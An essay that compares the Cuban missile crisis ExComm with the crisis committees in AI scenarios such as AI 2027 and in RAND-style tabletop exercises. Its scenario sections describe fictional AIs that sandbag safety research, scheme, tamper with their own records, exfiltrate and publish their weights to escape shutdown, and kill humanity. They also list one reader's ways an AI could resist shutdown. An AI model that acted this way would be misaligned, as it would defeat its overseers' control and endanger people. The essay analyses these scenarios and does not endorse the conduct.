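# The crisis committee in AI scenarios and tabletop exercises

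## What was the ExComm, and did it decide the missile crisis?

A crisis committee is a small group that meets to make or recommend one urgent decision. Real governments form such groups, and they are also common in writing about advanced AI, where the turning point of a story or role-play exercise is often a closed meeting. In a typical example, the online story *AI 2027*, the White House and a fictional company, OpenBrain, set up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives. Researchers warn the committee that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers, and ask that the company stop using it internally. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and people eventually lose control of the system's successors.

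*AI 2027* is a scenario, a written account of how the future might unfold, offered as plausible but not necessarily likely. (*AI 2027* describes itself as its writers' best guess, but also as one of many possible futures.) In a tabletop exercise, people talk their way through an invented situation of the same kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of these exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation. Each lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players. In some runs they act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council, which meets without the president and sends him recommendations. A facilitator runs the exercise and plays the national security adviser. In each of two rounds, the players receive news and then decide what to advise.

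The scene resembles the ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, which advised President John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It takes five things for granted:

1. Few people hold the authority to decide.
2. One choice settles the matter.
3. A deadline forces that choice.
4. The group knows enough.
5. Those outside the room comply.

Readers can check each of these factual claims against a real crisis. The missile crisis is the natural place to start because it is the best-known case and few crisis committees have left such a full record.

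### The familiar story

In mid-October 1962 a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy saw the pictures on 16 October and called in his advisers that morning. The historian Sheldon Stern counts fifteen men in the room in his day-by-day account of the crisis for History News Network.

Membership varied slightly from meeting to meeting. The Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council*, a catalogue page for one of the recordings, lists fifteen people on 27 October, including the president. The group included Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. It also included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, CIA director John McCone,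 Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman General Maxwell Taylor and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and counsel. The other five were senior State and Defense department officials, including Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow.

Kennedy's advisers argued in secret for six days. The military chiefs wanted air strikes on the missile sites, followed by an invasion. Others preferred a naval blockade, which would stop further weapons from arriving and leave the next move to Moscow. Time seemed short because the missiles would soon be ready to fire. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. Soviet ships sailing towards the blockade line then created a second deadline, but on 24 October the ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back.

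On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. In the familiar version, the ExComm cleverly answered the first message and ignored the second, and Khrushchev gave in on 28 October.

### The books and films behind it

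Much of this version comes from Robert Kennedy's short memoir *Thirteen Days*, which Sorensen helped put together and which came out in 1969, a year after Kennedy's murder. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role, still common in the literature nearly four decades later, to that memoir. In the memoir, the advisers speak as equals, with no rank or chairman, and spend more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else. Robert Kennedy consistently argues against bombing. The television film *The Missiles of October* (1974) and the film *Thirteen Days* (2000) brought the committee's meetings to a wider audience.

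Students of government learned about the crisis from another book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He recounts the crisis three times, each time using a different model of how governments act.

The first, the rational actor model, treats a government as if it were one person who picks the option that best serves their goals. On this view, Kennedy chose the blockade because it was forceful without killing anyone and left Khrushchev room to retreat.

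In Allison's organisational model, a government is a loose collection of large bodies, each with its own routines. Leaders can choose only from what those bodies are ready to do, and have limited control over how they do it. Soviet crews, for instance, laid out the missile sites in Cuba to their standard pattern with little camouflage, which helped American analysts recognise them. Partly because the US Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile, its planners would not promise to destroy them all, which counted against the air strike.

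In the last model, governmental politics, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and stakes. The decision may not be exactly what any of them wanted.

The crisis committee in fiction draws mostly on the rational actor and governmental politics models, in that powerful people argue and then the state acts as one. Storytellers use the organisational model much less, although it best fits the most dangerous events of the crisis. Allison wrote the first edition without access to the main source, which was still secret.

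### What the tapes contain

Kennedy recorded the meetings with hidden microphones he had installed in the White House, and almost nobody else in the room knew. The Kennedy Library began to release transcripts in the 1980s and opened most of the recordings in the 1990s.

Stern was the library's historian and says he was the first person outside the ExComm to hear the recordings. He had expected them to confirm Robert Kennedy's account in *Thirteen Days*. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he goes through that account claim by claim and calls it largely fictional. Robert Kennedy did object to bombing the missile sites on the first day, and a sympathetic biographer later quoted his words as proof of a peaceful temper. In context, he was complaining that bombing was too weak and that he wanted an invasion. Rusk, whom *Thirteen Days* describes as frequently absent,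 attended nineteen of the twenty recorded meetings. McNamara, supposedly the blockade's strongest advocate, kept calling for a full invasion and opposed a trade of missiles.

Stern also repeats a story that Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide to President Kennedy, read an early draft some months after the assassination and remarked, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Robert Kennedy, who was about to run for the Senate, is said to have replied that his brother was not running and he was.

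The most important correction concerns 27 October, when nearly all the advisers pressed Kennedy to refuse Khrushchev's demand that the US remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and he would not. He kept saying that the offer would look reasonable to most of the world. Historians call the reply to Khrushchev's first letter the "Trollope ploy", after a plot device in Anthony Trollope's novels. In Stern's view, it was a cover story for the bargain Kennedy actually struck. A committee did write the president's letters to Khrushchev, as Stern points out in another piece for History News Network, but the letter was only half of what Washington sent that night.

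Kennedy switched the tape recorder on himself, so there is no tape of the sessions that the advisers held without him at the State Department. There is also no tape of the meeting that settled the American offer.

### The smaller meeting

On the evening of 27 October, after a long ExComm session, Kennedy took a few of its members into the Oval Office. They agreed to send Robert Kennedy to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at once, and settled what he would say. According to Bundy's later account, Rusk suggested the crucial part, which was that there could be no public deal but the president was determined to take the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. The terms are fairly clear from Dobrynin's cables and the American papers. The Wilson Center, which has published many of the documents, gives them as a pledge not to invade Cuba and the removal of the missiles from Turkey in "four or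 five months".

Accounts differ on how firm the promise was. The National Security Archive, an independent research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, treats it as a plain exchange of missiles for missiles in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Bernstein, working from an earlier and smaller set of documents, called it a "hedged promise" in *Cuban Missile Crisis* and thought the documents left open what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. Rusk partly filled that gap in 1987 by disclosing that Kennedy had a fallback ready, in which the United Nations would propose the trade in public and the United States would accept, though nobody can say whether Kennedy would have used it.

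In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti name the only nine American officials who knew of the assurance at the time. The Miller Center's list for that day includes all nine and six other members of the ExComm: the vice president, the treasury secretary, the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two senior officials from State and Defense. These six had advised on the crisis for twelve days but did not know that the assurance was part of how it ended.

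The president and others who knew of the bargain worked to keep it secret. According to the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy returned a letter in which Khrushchev had put the bargain in writing, because it could one day ruin his career. The president told former president Harry Truman that he had rejected the Soviet demand to remove the missiles from Turkey. He also secretly edited a magazine article that blamed his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, for wanting such a trade. Rusk's line about being "eyeball to eyeball" with a rival who blinked comes from that article. Sorensen later admitted that he had cut the bargain out of Robert Kennedy's diaries when he edited *Thirteen Days*. So the first generation of readers, including Allison, learned about the ExComm from people who were hiding what had happened after it adjourned that evening.

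### In Moscow

The outcome also depended on whether Khrushchev accepted the American offer, and he had a committee of his own, the Presidium, the inner council of the Communist Party. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used its records for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), found that he told his colleagues on 25 October that the missiles could be removed if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Two days later he judged that an attack was less likely than he had feared, so he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. On the 28th, he was already arguing for retreat when word of Robert Kennedy's visit to Dobrynin came in. If that sequence is right, even the secret offer did less than the Americans supposed, because it only eased an unpleasant decision that he had largely reached already.

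The crisis was also shorter for Khrushchev. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* records that he later spoke to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný of "six days that shook the world", counting from Kennedy's broadcast of 22 October. The ExComm's secret week of debate, which features heavily in films about the committee, took place before he knew there was a crisis.

### Beyond the reach of both capitals

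On 27 October several people with weapons acted on their own judgement, or nearly did.

A Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not ordered the attack. Stern, writing for History News Network, says Khrushchev was furious and forbade any further firing without his direct order. Cuban gunners shot at low-flying American planes the same day on Fidel Castro's orders, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). In Washington, the loss of the U-2 led to demands for an attack on the missile batteries. Kennedy did not act on them and turned the discussion back to Turkey.

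Another U-2 had lost its way near the North Pole and flown into Soviet airspace. It was there for an hour and a quarter, and the Air Force told neither Kennedy nor McNamara at the time, as the journalist Michael Dobbs discovered from documents in the National Security Archive's *Missing Over the Soviet Union* (2008). Pentagon records show that McNamara heard at 1:41 p.m., which HistoryNet calculates was 101 minutes after the plane crossed the border. On those figures, the pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had left Soviet airspace nearly half an hour before McNamara learned of the flight. Kennedy commented that there is always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word. According to the National Security Archive, the American fighters that took off from Alaska to protect Maultsby carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads.

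The third episode took place in the Atlantic, and historians still argue about it. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that their captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. Washington did not know about these torpedoes. The US Navy planned to drop small explosive charges as a signal to surface, and the State Department sent Moscow a description of the procedure, but the captains later said it never reached them. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the charges in a meeting as a way to bring submarines up without a fight.

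Destroyers found one of the four submarines, B-59, on 27 October and forced it to the surface. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept team on board. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his account, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the submarine was still submerged and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

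Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, American planes flew low over the conning tower with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not there, and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public account, from 1997, he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and left out his own role. The National Security Archive (2022), which published that account in English, reads it as a veiled confirmation.

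The rules for firing the torpedo are also uncertain. Peace News, a campaigning magazine that has compared the accounts, says Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers. By another account, a weapons officer on a different submarine insisted that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. The popular claim that one man's veto saved the world therefore goes further than the testimony supports. It seems safe to say that a frightened captain, out of touch with Moscow, came close enough to using a nuclear weapon that his fellow officers remembered it decades later, and that the ExComm could not have stopped him.

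### What the deliberation achieved

The ExComm's defenders have a good case that the advisers did their job by talking long enough for Kennedy to reconsider an air strike. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *A Short History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* says that by the evening of 16 October he was convinced that at least a limited strike was necessary, and that he didn't settle on the blockade until the 20th. Kennedy said on television that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first day. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and could have been followed by an invasion. The blockade gave Khrushchev a week to change his mind. The psychologist Irving Janis even used the advisers as a model of how a group can avoid groupthink.

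The group also contributed to the final bargain without knowing it. McNamara and others argued in its meetings that the Jupiters were obsolete and that submarines armed with Polaris missiles would protect Turkey better. According to Burr and Nuti, those discussions contained the main elements of the plan Washington later used to carry out its secret promise.

This defence is persuasive for the first week of the crisis but weaker for the second. Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962* notes that the ExComm lost influence once the crisis was public and private channels to the Soviets had opened. The idea of a trade did not come from its debates either. Stevenson, who was not a regular member, urged it on Kennedy almost at once, in a memorandum after their private talk on 16 October. A review of the published transcripts in the Los Angeles Times (1997) finds that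 Kennedy already thought that day that the Jupiters would have to go. He held to the idea against the advice of most of his advisers. The committee helped talk Kennedy out of a bad first choice, but it did not decide the crisis, which ended when he bypassed most of its members to make an offer and Khrushchev chose to retreat.

### The five assumptions in 1962

The scene is close to the truth about authority, but it puts too many people in charge. The ExComm could only advise, and President Kennedy could overrule a majority of its members, as he did over the missiles in Turkey. A 6–4 vote would not have been binding. This was true only of the American government. Khrushchev held equal authority on the Soviet side, Castro commanded his own guns, and for a few hours some junior commanders could in practice have started a war.

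No single decision settled the crisis. The blockade, the restraint after Anderson's death and the secret offer were decided separately, and a different choice on any of them might have ended badly. The usual count of thirteen days is an American one. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) instead counts fifty-nine, from 4 October, when Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba, to 1 December, when the last of them left.

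The deadlines are harder to judge, because the pressure was real but the leaders had set much of the time limit themselves and could move it. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs noted that "the president has a feeling that time is running out", a line reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he needed an answer the next day. But the dominant deadline in the first week had been the day the missiles became ready to fire, and by the 27th the CIA judged most of the medium-range sites operational. President Kennedy still did not attack. That evening, when McNamara proposed calling up troopships for an invasion, the president asked him to wait, because "what we're tryin' to do is get a settlement of this".

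The group did not know enough about the Soviet forces in Cuba. Photo analysts had spotted launchers for short-range Luna missiles on 25 October, but American policymakers learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for them were already on the island, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy also did not know that 42,000 Soviet troops were waiting to resist a landing, Dobbs said in The Moscow Times' *US Displays Secret Records From Cuban Missile Crisis*. The invasion that several advisers recommended would have faced both. Kennedy's suspicion that he was missing something served him well, and most of his advisers seem to have had less of it.

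Compliance failed in small ways throughout 27 October and came slowly afterwards. Kennedy could not simply order the Jupiters home, because they belonged to an alliance. Turkey's defence minister told McNamara that their removal would leave his country in a condition of "aloneness". By late January 1963 the Turks had agreed only in principle, and the missiles did not leave until April. Secrecy made the removal harder. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official who did not know of the bargain, heard rumours of a trade and could not believe them. Burr and Nuti recount that in November he and a colleague gave a memorandum for the president to Rusk, who was one of the nine people who knew that Kennedy had already promised to remove the missiles. In it they argued against removing them, or at least for delaying it.

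## How do written AI scenarios stage the decisive choice?

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* decides by vote what the company does next, whereas the ExComm could only advise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the story with four others and published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. The group has since published two more accounts of how governments might face the same danger, and its depiction of who decides has changed a good deal.

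### The vote in *AI 2027*

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any person. Some of the company's safety researchers suspect it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause.

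The White House is worried about Agent-4, job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It considers replacing the chief executive and drops the idea when employees protest. Instead it expands an existing government contract to create the Oversight Committee. The story names no members, but the 6–4 vote implies that there are ten. Nothing at this point indicates that the president is present.

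The case against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, which would be odd unless Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes that read the system's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. Experiments on models that the researchers deliberately made deceptive show that OpenBrain's methods would probably miss a scheming AI, but not that Agent-4 is one. The committee therefore knows much less than the reader, who learned a chapter earlier that Agent-4 is working against the company.

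The committee has no set deadline either. The time pressure comes from its narrow lead over DeepCent, the Chinese rival. Those who want to carry on argue that the lead would not survive a slowdown unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military force, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

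*AI 2027* then splits into two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in both. In the "race" ending it votes to carry on, which in practice means something close to the chief executive's compromise. In the "slowdown" ending it votes to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote each time, two of them have changed sides. *AI 2027* explains the slowdown vote only by public pressure and the members' own fears, which are also present in the "race" version.

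Neither the vote nor the chapters before it refer to the Cuban missile crisis, so any likeness to the ExComm is the reader's inference. The closest reference is in the earlier chapters, which describe the mood in government as being as grim as "the worst part of the Cold War".

### What the vote settles

In the race ending of AI 2027, people have several more chances to stop after the ten committee members vote the wrong way. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain could stop there, but it puts Agent-5 to work in November "after some debate". The committee has another chance when it considers giving Agent-5 more autonomy, although by then Agent-5 controls most of the evidence that members see. Then China's leader, frightened by his own experts, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop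 while he is winning, and he turns the offer down. The narrator waits until the end of December to remark that people have probably lost their last chance of control. In mid-2030, the AI that succeeds Agent-5 releases biological weapons to kill humanity.

In the slowdown ending, the vote itself decides even less. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies, unable to agree on a story, contradict one another. OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off only after these contradictions provide the proof that the committee lacked. The committee had voted to investigate, a more modest decision than choosing humanity's future and probably easier to defend on weak evidence. The vote resembles the 1962 blockade of Cuba in that it bought time and left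 other options open.

Many more choices follow. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The companies' leaders agree in exchange for places in the merged project. Later the president consults his advisers and the committee about China, and rejects a compromise in favour of trying to win outright.

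The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and it must approve any change to the rules that the AIs follow. By March 2028 its members are arguing over which candidates in the presidential election may use the best AI as a campaign adviser. They also discuss whether the AI should serve the interests of all humanity, of Americans, or of the committee members themselves, weighted equally. Some members had earlier fantasised about taking over the world.

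In the hopeful "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, people keep control of AI, but only ten to twenty people hold that control. AI 2027 expresses unease about this. It presents the ending as an attempt to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from that starting point, and does not recommend it as a plan, though it does endorse slowing down as the better vote.

### What Agent-4 does while the committee talks

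The slowdown ending also requires Agent-4 to wait quietly for the result, and one reader objected that it had no reason to. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, and presumably both factions at the company consult it. It could have hidden a way back into the network in case of a shutdown, let a competitor steal its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) and blamed the difficulty of defending against hackers, or leaked damaging facts about committee members who favoured caution. The reader also wondered how engineers could plan and test a lock on the shared memory without alerting the system that guards the network.

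The scenario team replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at office politics. The committee might also have acted before Agent-4 found out, and trying to escape would have been very risky for it. And if Agent-4 had swayed the committee, the scenario would have led to the race ending, so the objection counts only against the slowdown ending. That last point is fair, but it is a large concession, because it means the better ending depends on a superhuman system misjudging its position when it had the most to lose. The team also admitted that nobody had tried these strategies in its own tabletop exercises, perhaps for lack of imagination, and rated the objection the best so far.

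In his comments on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Kokotajlo later called it a flaw of the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. His criticism concerns compliance, one of the five assumptions behind the committee scene. *AI 2027* gives some thought to whether executives and rival companies will go along with a decision to slow down, but its first version assumed that the AI, whose compliance matters most, would do so.

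### Three companies, a month apart

The 2026 scenario changes two things about the original. Agent-4 now resists, and OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. The main writer kept the date at 2027 to see what those changes would do, although the group no longer treats that year as its central forecast.

Some scenarios divide the decisive choice among several groups. In one, executives at several companies argue over whether to release their newest models, and the side that fears losing customers and investors prevails. A NeuroMorph model then removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Congress passes a law requiring companies to give the Department of Energy their models' weights for testing. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's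 model, Elara-3, to examine each other for signs of misalignment.

The examination takes a week and the results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records. Government experts judge Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned". The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

One man now makes the formal choice, without a committee vote, even though the story involves more companies. But his choice settles much less. Agent-4 had foreseen that OpenBrain might turn against it and had let Chinese hackers steal its weights a few weeks earlier, one of the moves the reader had suggested. DeepCent freezes its own copies for its own reasons, but by then Agent-4 has secretly copied its weights to computing centres elsewhere. On 5 November it publishes them across the internet, so any government with enough computing power can run it. More than a dozen governments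 refuse American terms and begin running it.

The White House does create an Oversight Committee, but only after the shutdown, and it later gives close allies a limited vote. By then the important decisions are being made in many capitals. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. The scenario describes the tension as the worst since the Cold War, again without mentioning the missile crisis. Three AIs work out a settlement that includes an arms control treaty for the humans and a secret division of outer space that leaves three-quarters to the two misaligned systems. Elara-3 reports the terms to the White House, which accepts because it sees no other way forward.

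The scenario's treatment of the shutdown is the more believable of the two, at least about what an order can achieve. Once copies of a model exist beyond the president's reach, he can control little beyond what happens at OpenBrain. The scenario is less convincing about how quickly everything gets resolved. Kokotajlo himself found so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he added that players in the group's exercises often produce something similar.

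### A plan with no final meeting

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a different kind of work, a recommendation titled *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the new work a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

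Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first is to buy time by banning the runaway process in which AIs rapidly improve AI. Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders could check their work. Other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders because research would be slower and more open, which Kokotajlo regards as a benefit. Finally, the parties would keep the arrangement reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the delay, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the one it had prevented. To avoid that, the parties would destroy the data centres built since the deal began.

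In the slowdown ending published in 2025, the president protects America's lead by merging rival companies into one project under a single body, the Oversight Committee. Under the group's 2026 plan, control of the most capable AIs by a few chief executives or a president would be a failure. The two works differ partly because the first was meant as a forecast, which its writers had said they did not endorse. The later plan is therefore a better guide than the Oversight Committee to the group's idea of good government.

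The plan begins with a choice that, according to Rodriguez, a US president would face in 2028 or 2029 and a Chinese leader would also have to make. After that, no single body would make the decisions. Each country would regulate its own companies and inspect what the others were doing, and the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers still could not make AI safe. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to be constantly on the phone to one another. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two governments planned campaigns together while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb.

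The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably would not listen.

### Scenarios by other writers

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by another former OpenAI researcher, came out ten months before *AI 2027* and describes a similar room but no vote. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take over the race to build AGI, in a venture he called "The Project". A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the last stage would play out in a SCIF, a room protected for classified work. Those in charge would mainly have to decide how to use their lead over China, which would leave time to deal with safety problems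 if it were a year or two but not if it were a month or two. Aschenbrenner's model is the Manhattan Project, and any comparison with Kennedy's advisers is the reader's own.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a disaster in which no committee meets to make the decisive choice. In its main story, companies adopt AI tools that manage staff and make business decisions. The more a company automates, the faster it can trade, so others follow, and the automated companies come to deal mostly with one another. People eventually agree that the system is harming them, but by then they depend on it and cannot stop it, and it uses up the land, water and air they need to live.

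Critch argues that it hardly matters who runs any one of these companies, because if one board refused to automate, a competitor would take its customers. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to much the same result whoever fills the roles. A crisis committee could still meet in Critch's scenario, and might even vote the right way, but it would lack the authority to carry out its decision.

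Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* (2025) chronicles companies, jobs and politics from 2025 to 2040. It has no scene in which a small group chooses for everyone else. There is little reason, then, to ask whether Critch's story or Laine's draws on the missile crisis.

| Work | Who decides | How many people | By when | Knowing what | Does the choice settle the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
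| *AI 2027* | Committee of company leaders and officials | Ten, judging by the vote | No date; a rival is two months behind | Circumstantial evidence against Agent-4 | It sets the direction, but later choices matter too |
| AI Futures Project, three-company scenario | The president | One, with expert advice | No date; fear of losing to China | Ambiguous test results | No; China already has a copy |
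| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | US and Chinese governments, later others | Two leaders at first, then hundreds of officials | 2028 or 2029 | Published research and inspections | No; governments can extend or abandon the deal |
| *Situational Awareness* | Heads of a government project | No figure | From 2027 or 2028 | Secret research | Largely, through many decisions inside the project |
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | Competing companies | No figure | No deadline | Mainly what is profitable | No single choice does |
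| *A History of the Future* | Companies, governments and the public | No figure | No deadline | Varies | No single choice does |

Six works, three of them from one group, are too small a sample to establish how common the committee scene is. Some of the writers leave it out, though they take the dangers of AI as seriously as those who include it.

### Why writers want a fork

The *AI 2027* team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started again whenever the result seemed implausible. They wrote the race ending first. They then wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so they had to find a point in the finished story where events could go differently.

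A committee is a convenient way to stage the decisive choice. Its members can state the arguments on each side in a page or two, and a close vote makes either result believable. The writer can then reverse the vote without changing any earlier chapter. Critch's story doesn't allow this, because a different ending would require changing thousands of business decisions, most of which would be dull to read about.

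A fork also allows a kind of experiment. The 2026 scenario's main writer calls his two changes "independent variables" and says that changing more would have made the analysis less clear. The method can be useful even if the events never happen. To make Agent-4 resist, he had to work out where a threatened AI might go for help, and Kokotajlo says he had not previously thought carefully about what two misaligned AIs would do if one government stole the other government's AI.

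The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on more than the committee's vote. It also requires that the copies of Agent-4 contradict one another, that the outside researchers build a safe replacement within months and that the heads of five companies give up their projects without going to court. Because the story splits at the vote, however, a reader who compares the two endings will naturally conclude that the vote made the difference. The matching 6–4 votes also wrongly suggest even odds, when the writers had chosen the race ending as the more plausible one.

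CFG, a Brussels think tank, arranges five scenarios by how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is, so readers can see that a world with only a few important developers is one of the starting assumptions. In a single story, they could easily mistake that assumption for a finding.

Convenience also affects which branch a writer follows. In the 2026 scenario, the treaty might hold or collapse into world war. The main writer thought both were plausible and followed the first largely because it was easier to model. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both, and was surprised that his final ending was so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He did not know whether the similarity reflected something real about the world or only the limits of his imagination.

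## How do tabletop exercises put players in a crisis committee?

In a tabletop exercise the players choose what happens next, so the outcome depends less on one writer's imagination. But the designers decide beforehand who gets a seat, what the players can do and how long they have. RAND's exercise puts everyone on a single committee. Two others, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, do not, but their rules also leave the important decisions to a few people who are short of time.

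### Crisis games before the ExComm

RAND was running political games by the mid-1950s. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, two of its social scientists, had specialists play the governments of different countries while referees ruled on whether their moves were plausible. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling ran games for American officials about a crisis over Berlin. Small groups in Washington were therefore rehearsing crises before the ExComm, Kennedy's group of advisers on Cuba, first met.

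In the 1990s RAND developed a series of exercises about nuclear weapons called "The Day After". Players dealt with a future crisis, watched it get worse, and then returned to the present to discuss what the government should have done beforehand. RAND calls its AI exercises "Day After AGI", and Smith and colleagues name the older method as their inspiration. Some of the AI sessions keep the return to the present, called backcasting.

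The designers of Intelligence Rising trace the game's roots further back. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) starts with the war games of the Prussian army and moves on to role-play in business, medicine and teaching. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) adds the nuclear games of the 1960s and the scenario planning that Herman Kahn pioneered at RAND. Its example from the missile crisis is Vasily Arkhipov, the officer aboard the submarine B-59. It pairs him with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, to show how much can depend on one person far from where leaders meet.

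The RAND and Intelligence Rising designers also both cite Edward Parson's 1996 essay "What Can You Learn from a Game?". According to Avin and colleagues' summary, role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, where nobody has a good list of the options, and where many complex organisations may have to work together. AI policy fits that description well, but a game with a dozen players represents the organisations less well, because one or two people have to stand in for each.

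The AI exercises probably resemble the ExComm of October 1962 because their designers copy the American government's real procedure for emergencies, rather than the ExComm itself. The ExComm was formally a committee of the National Security Council, and so is the Principals Committee. The president's absence is one clear difference. In that respect, RAND's exercise is closer to the sessions that Kennedy's advisers held without him at the State Department.

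### Two hours as the Principals Committee

Players in RAND's exercises need no preparation. Each takes a government post and represents its interests and responsibilities, without having to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless briefed otherwise, players assume that politics, alliances and technical weaknesses are much as they are today.

A turn begins with intelligence reports and public news. An expert briefs the players and takes questions. The facilitator then asks them what the United States should try to achieve, which of their staffs' options they prefer, and what each option might lead to. The players then agree on what to recommend to the president. The second turn repeats these steps with a new briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened but sometimes has just moved in an unexpected direction. At the end, the facilitator asks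 the players what they now think of their first answer.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a scenario RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is behind them.

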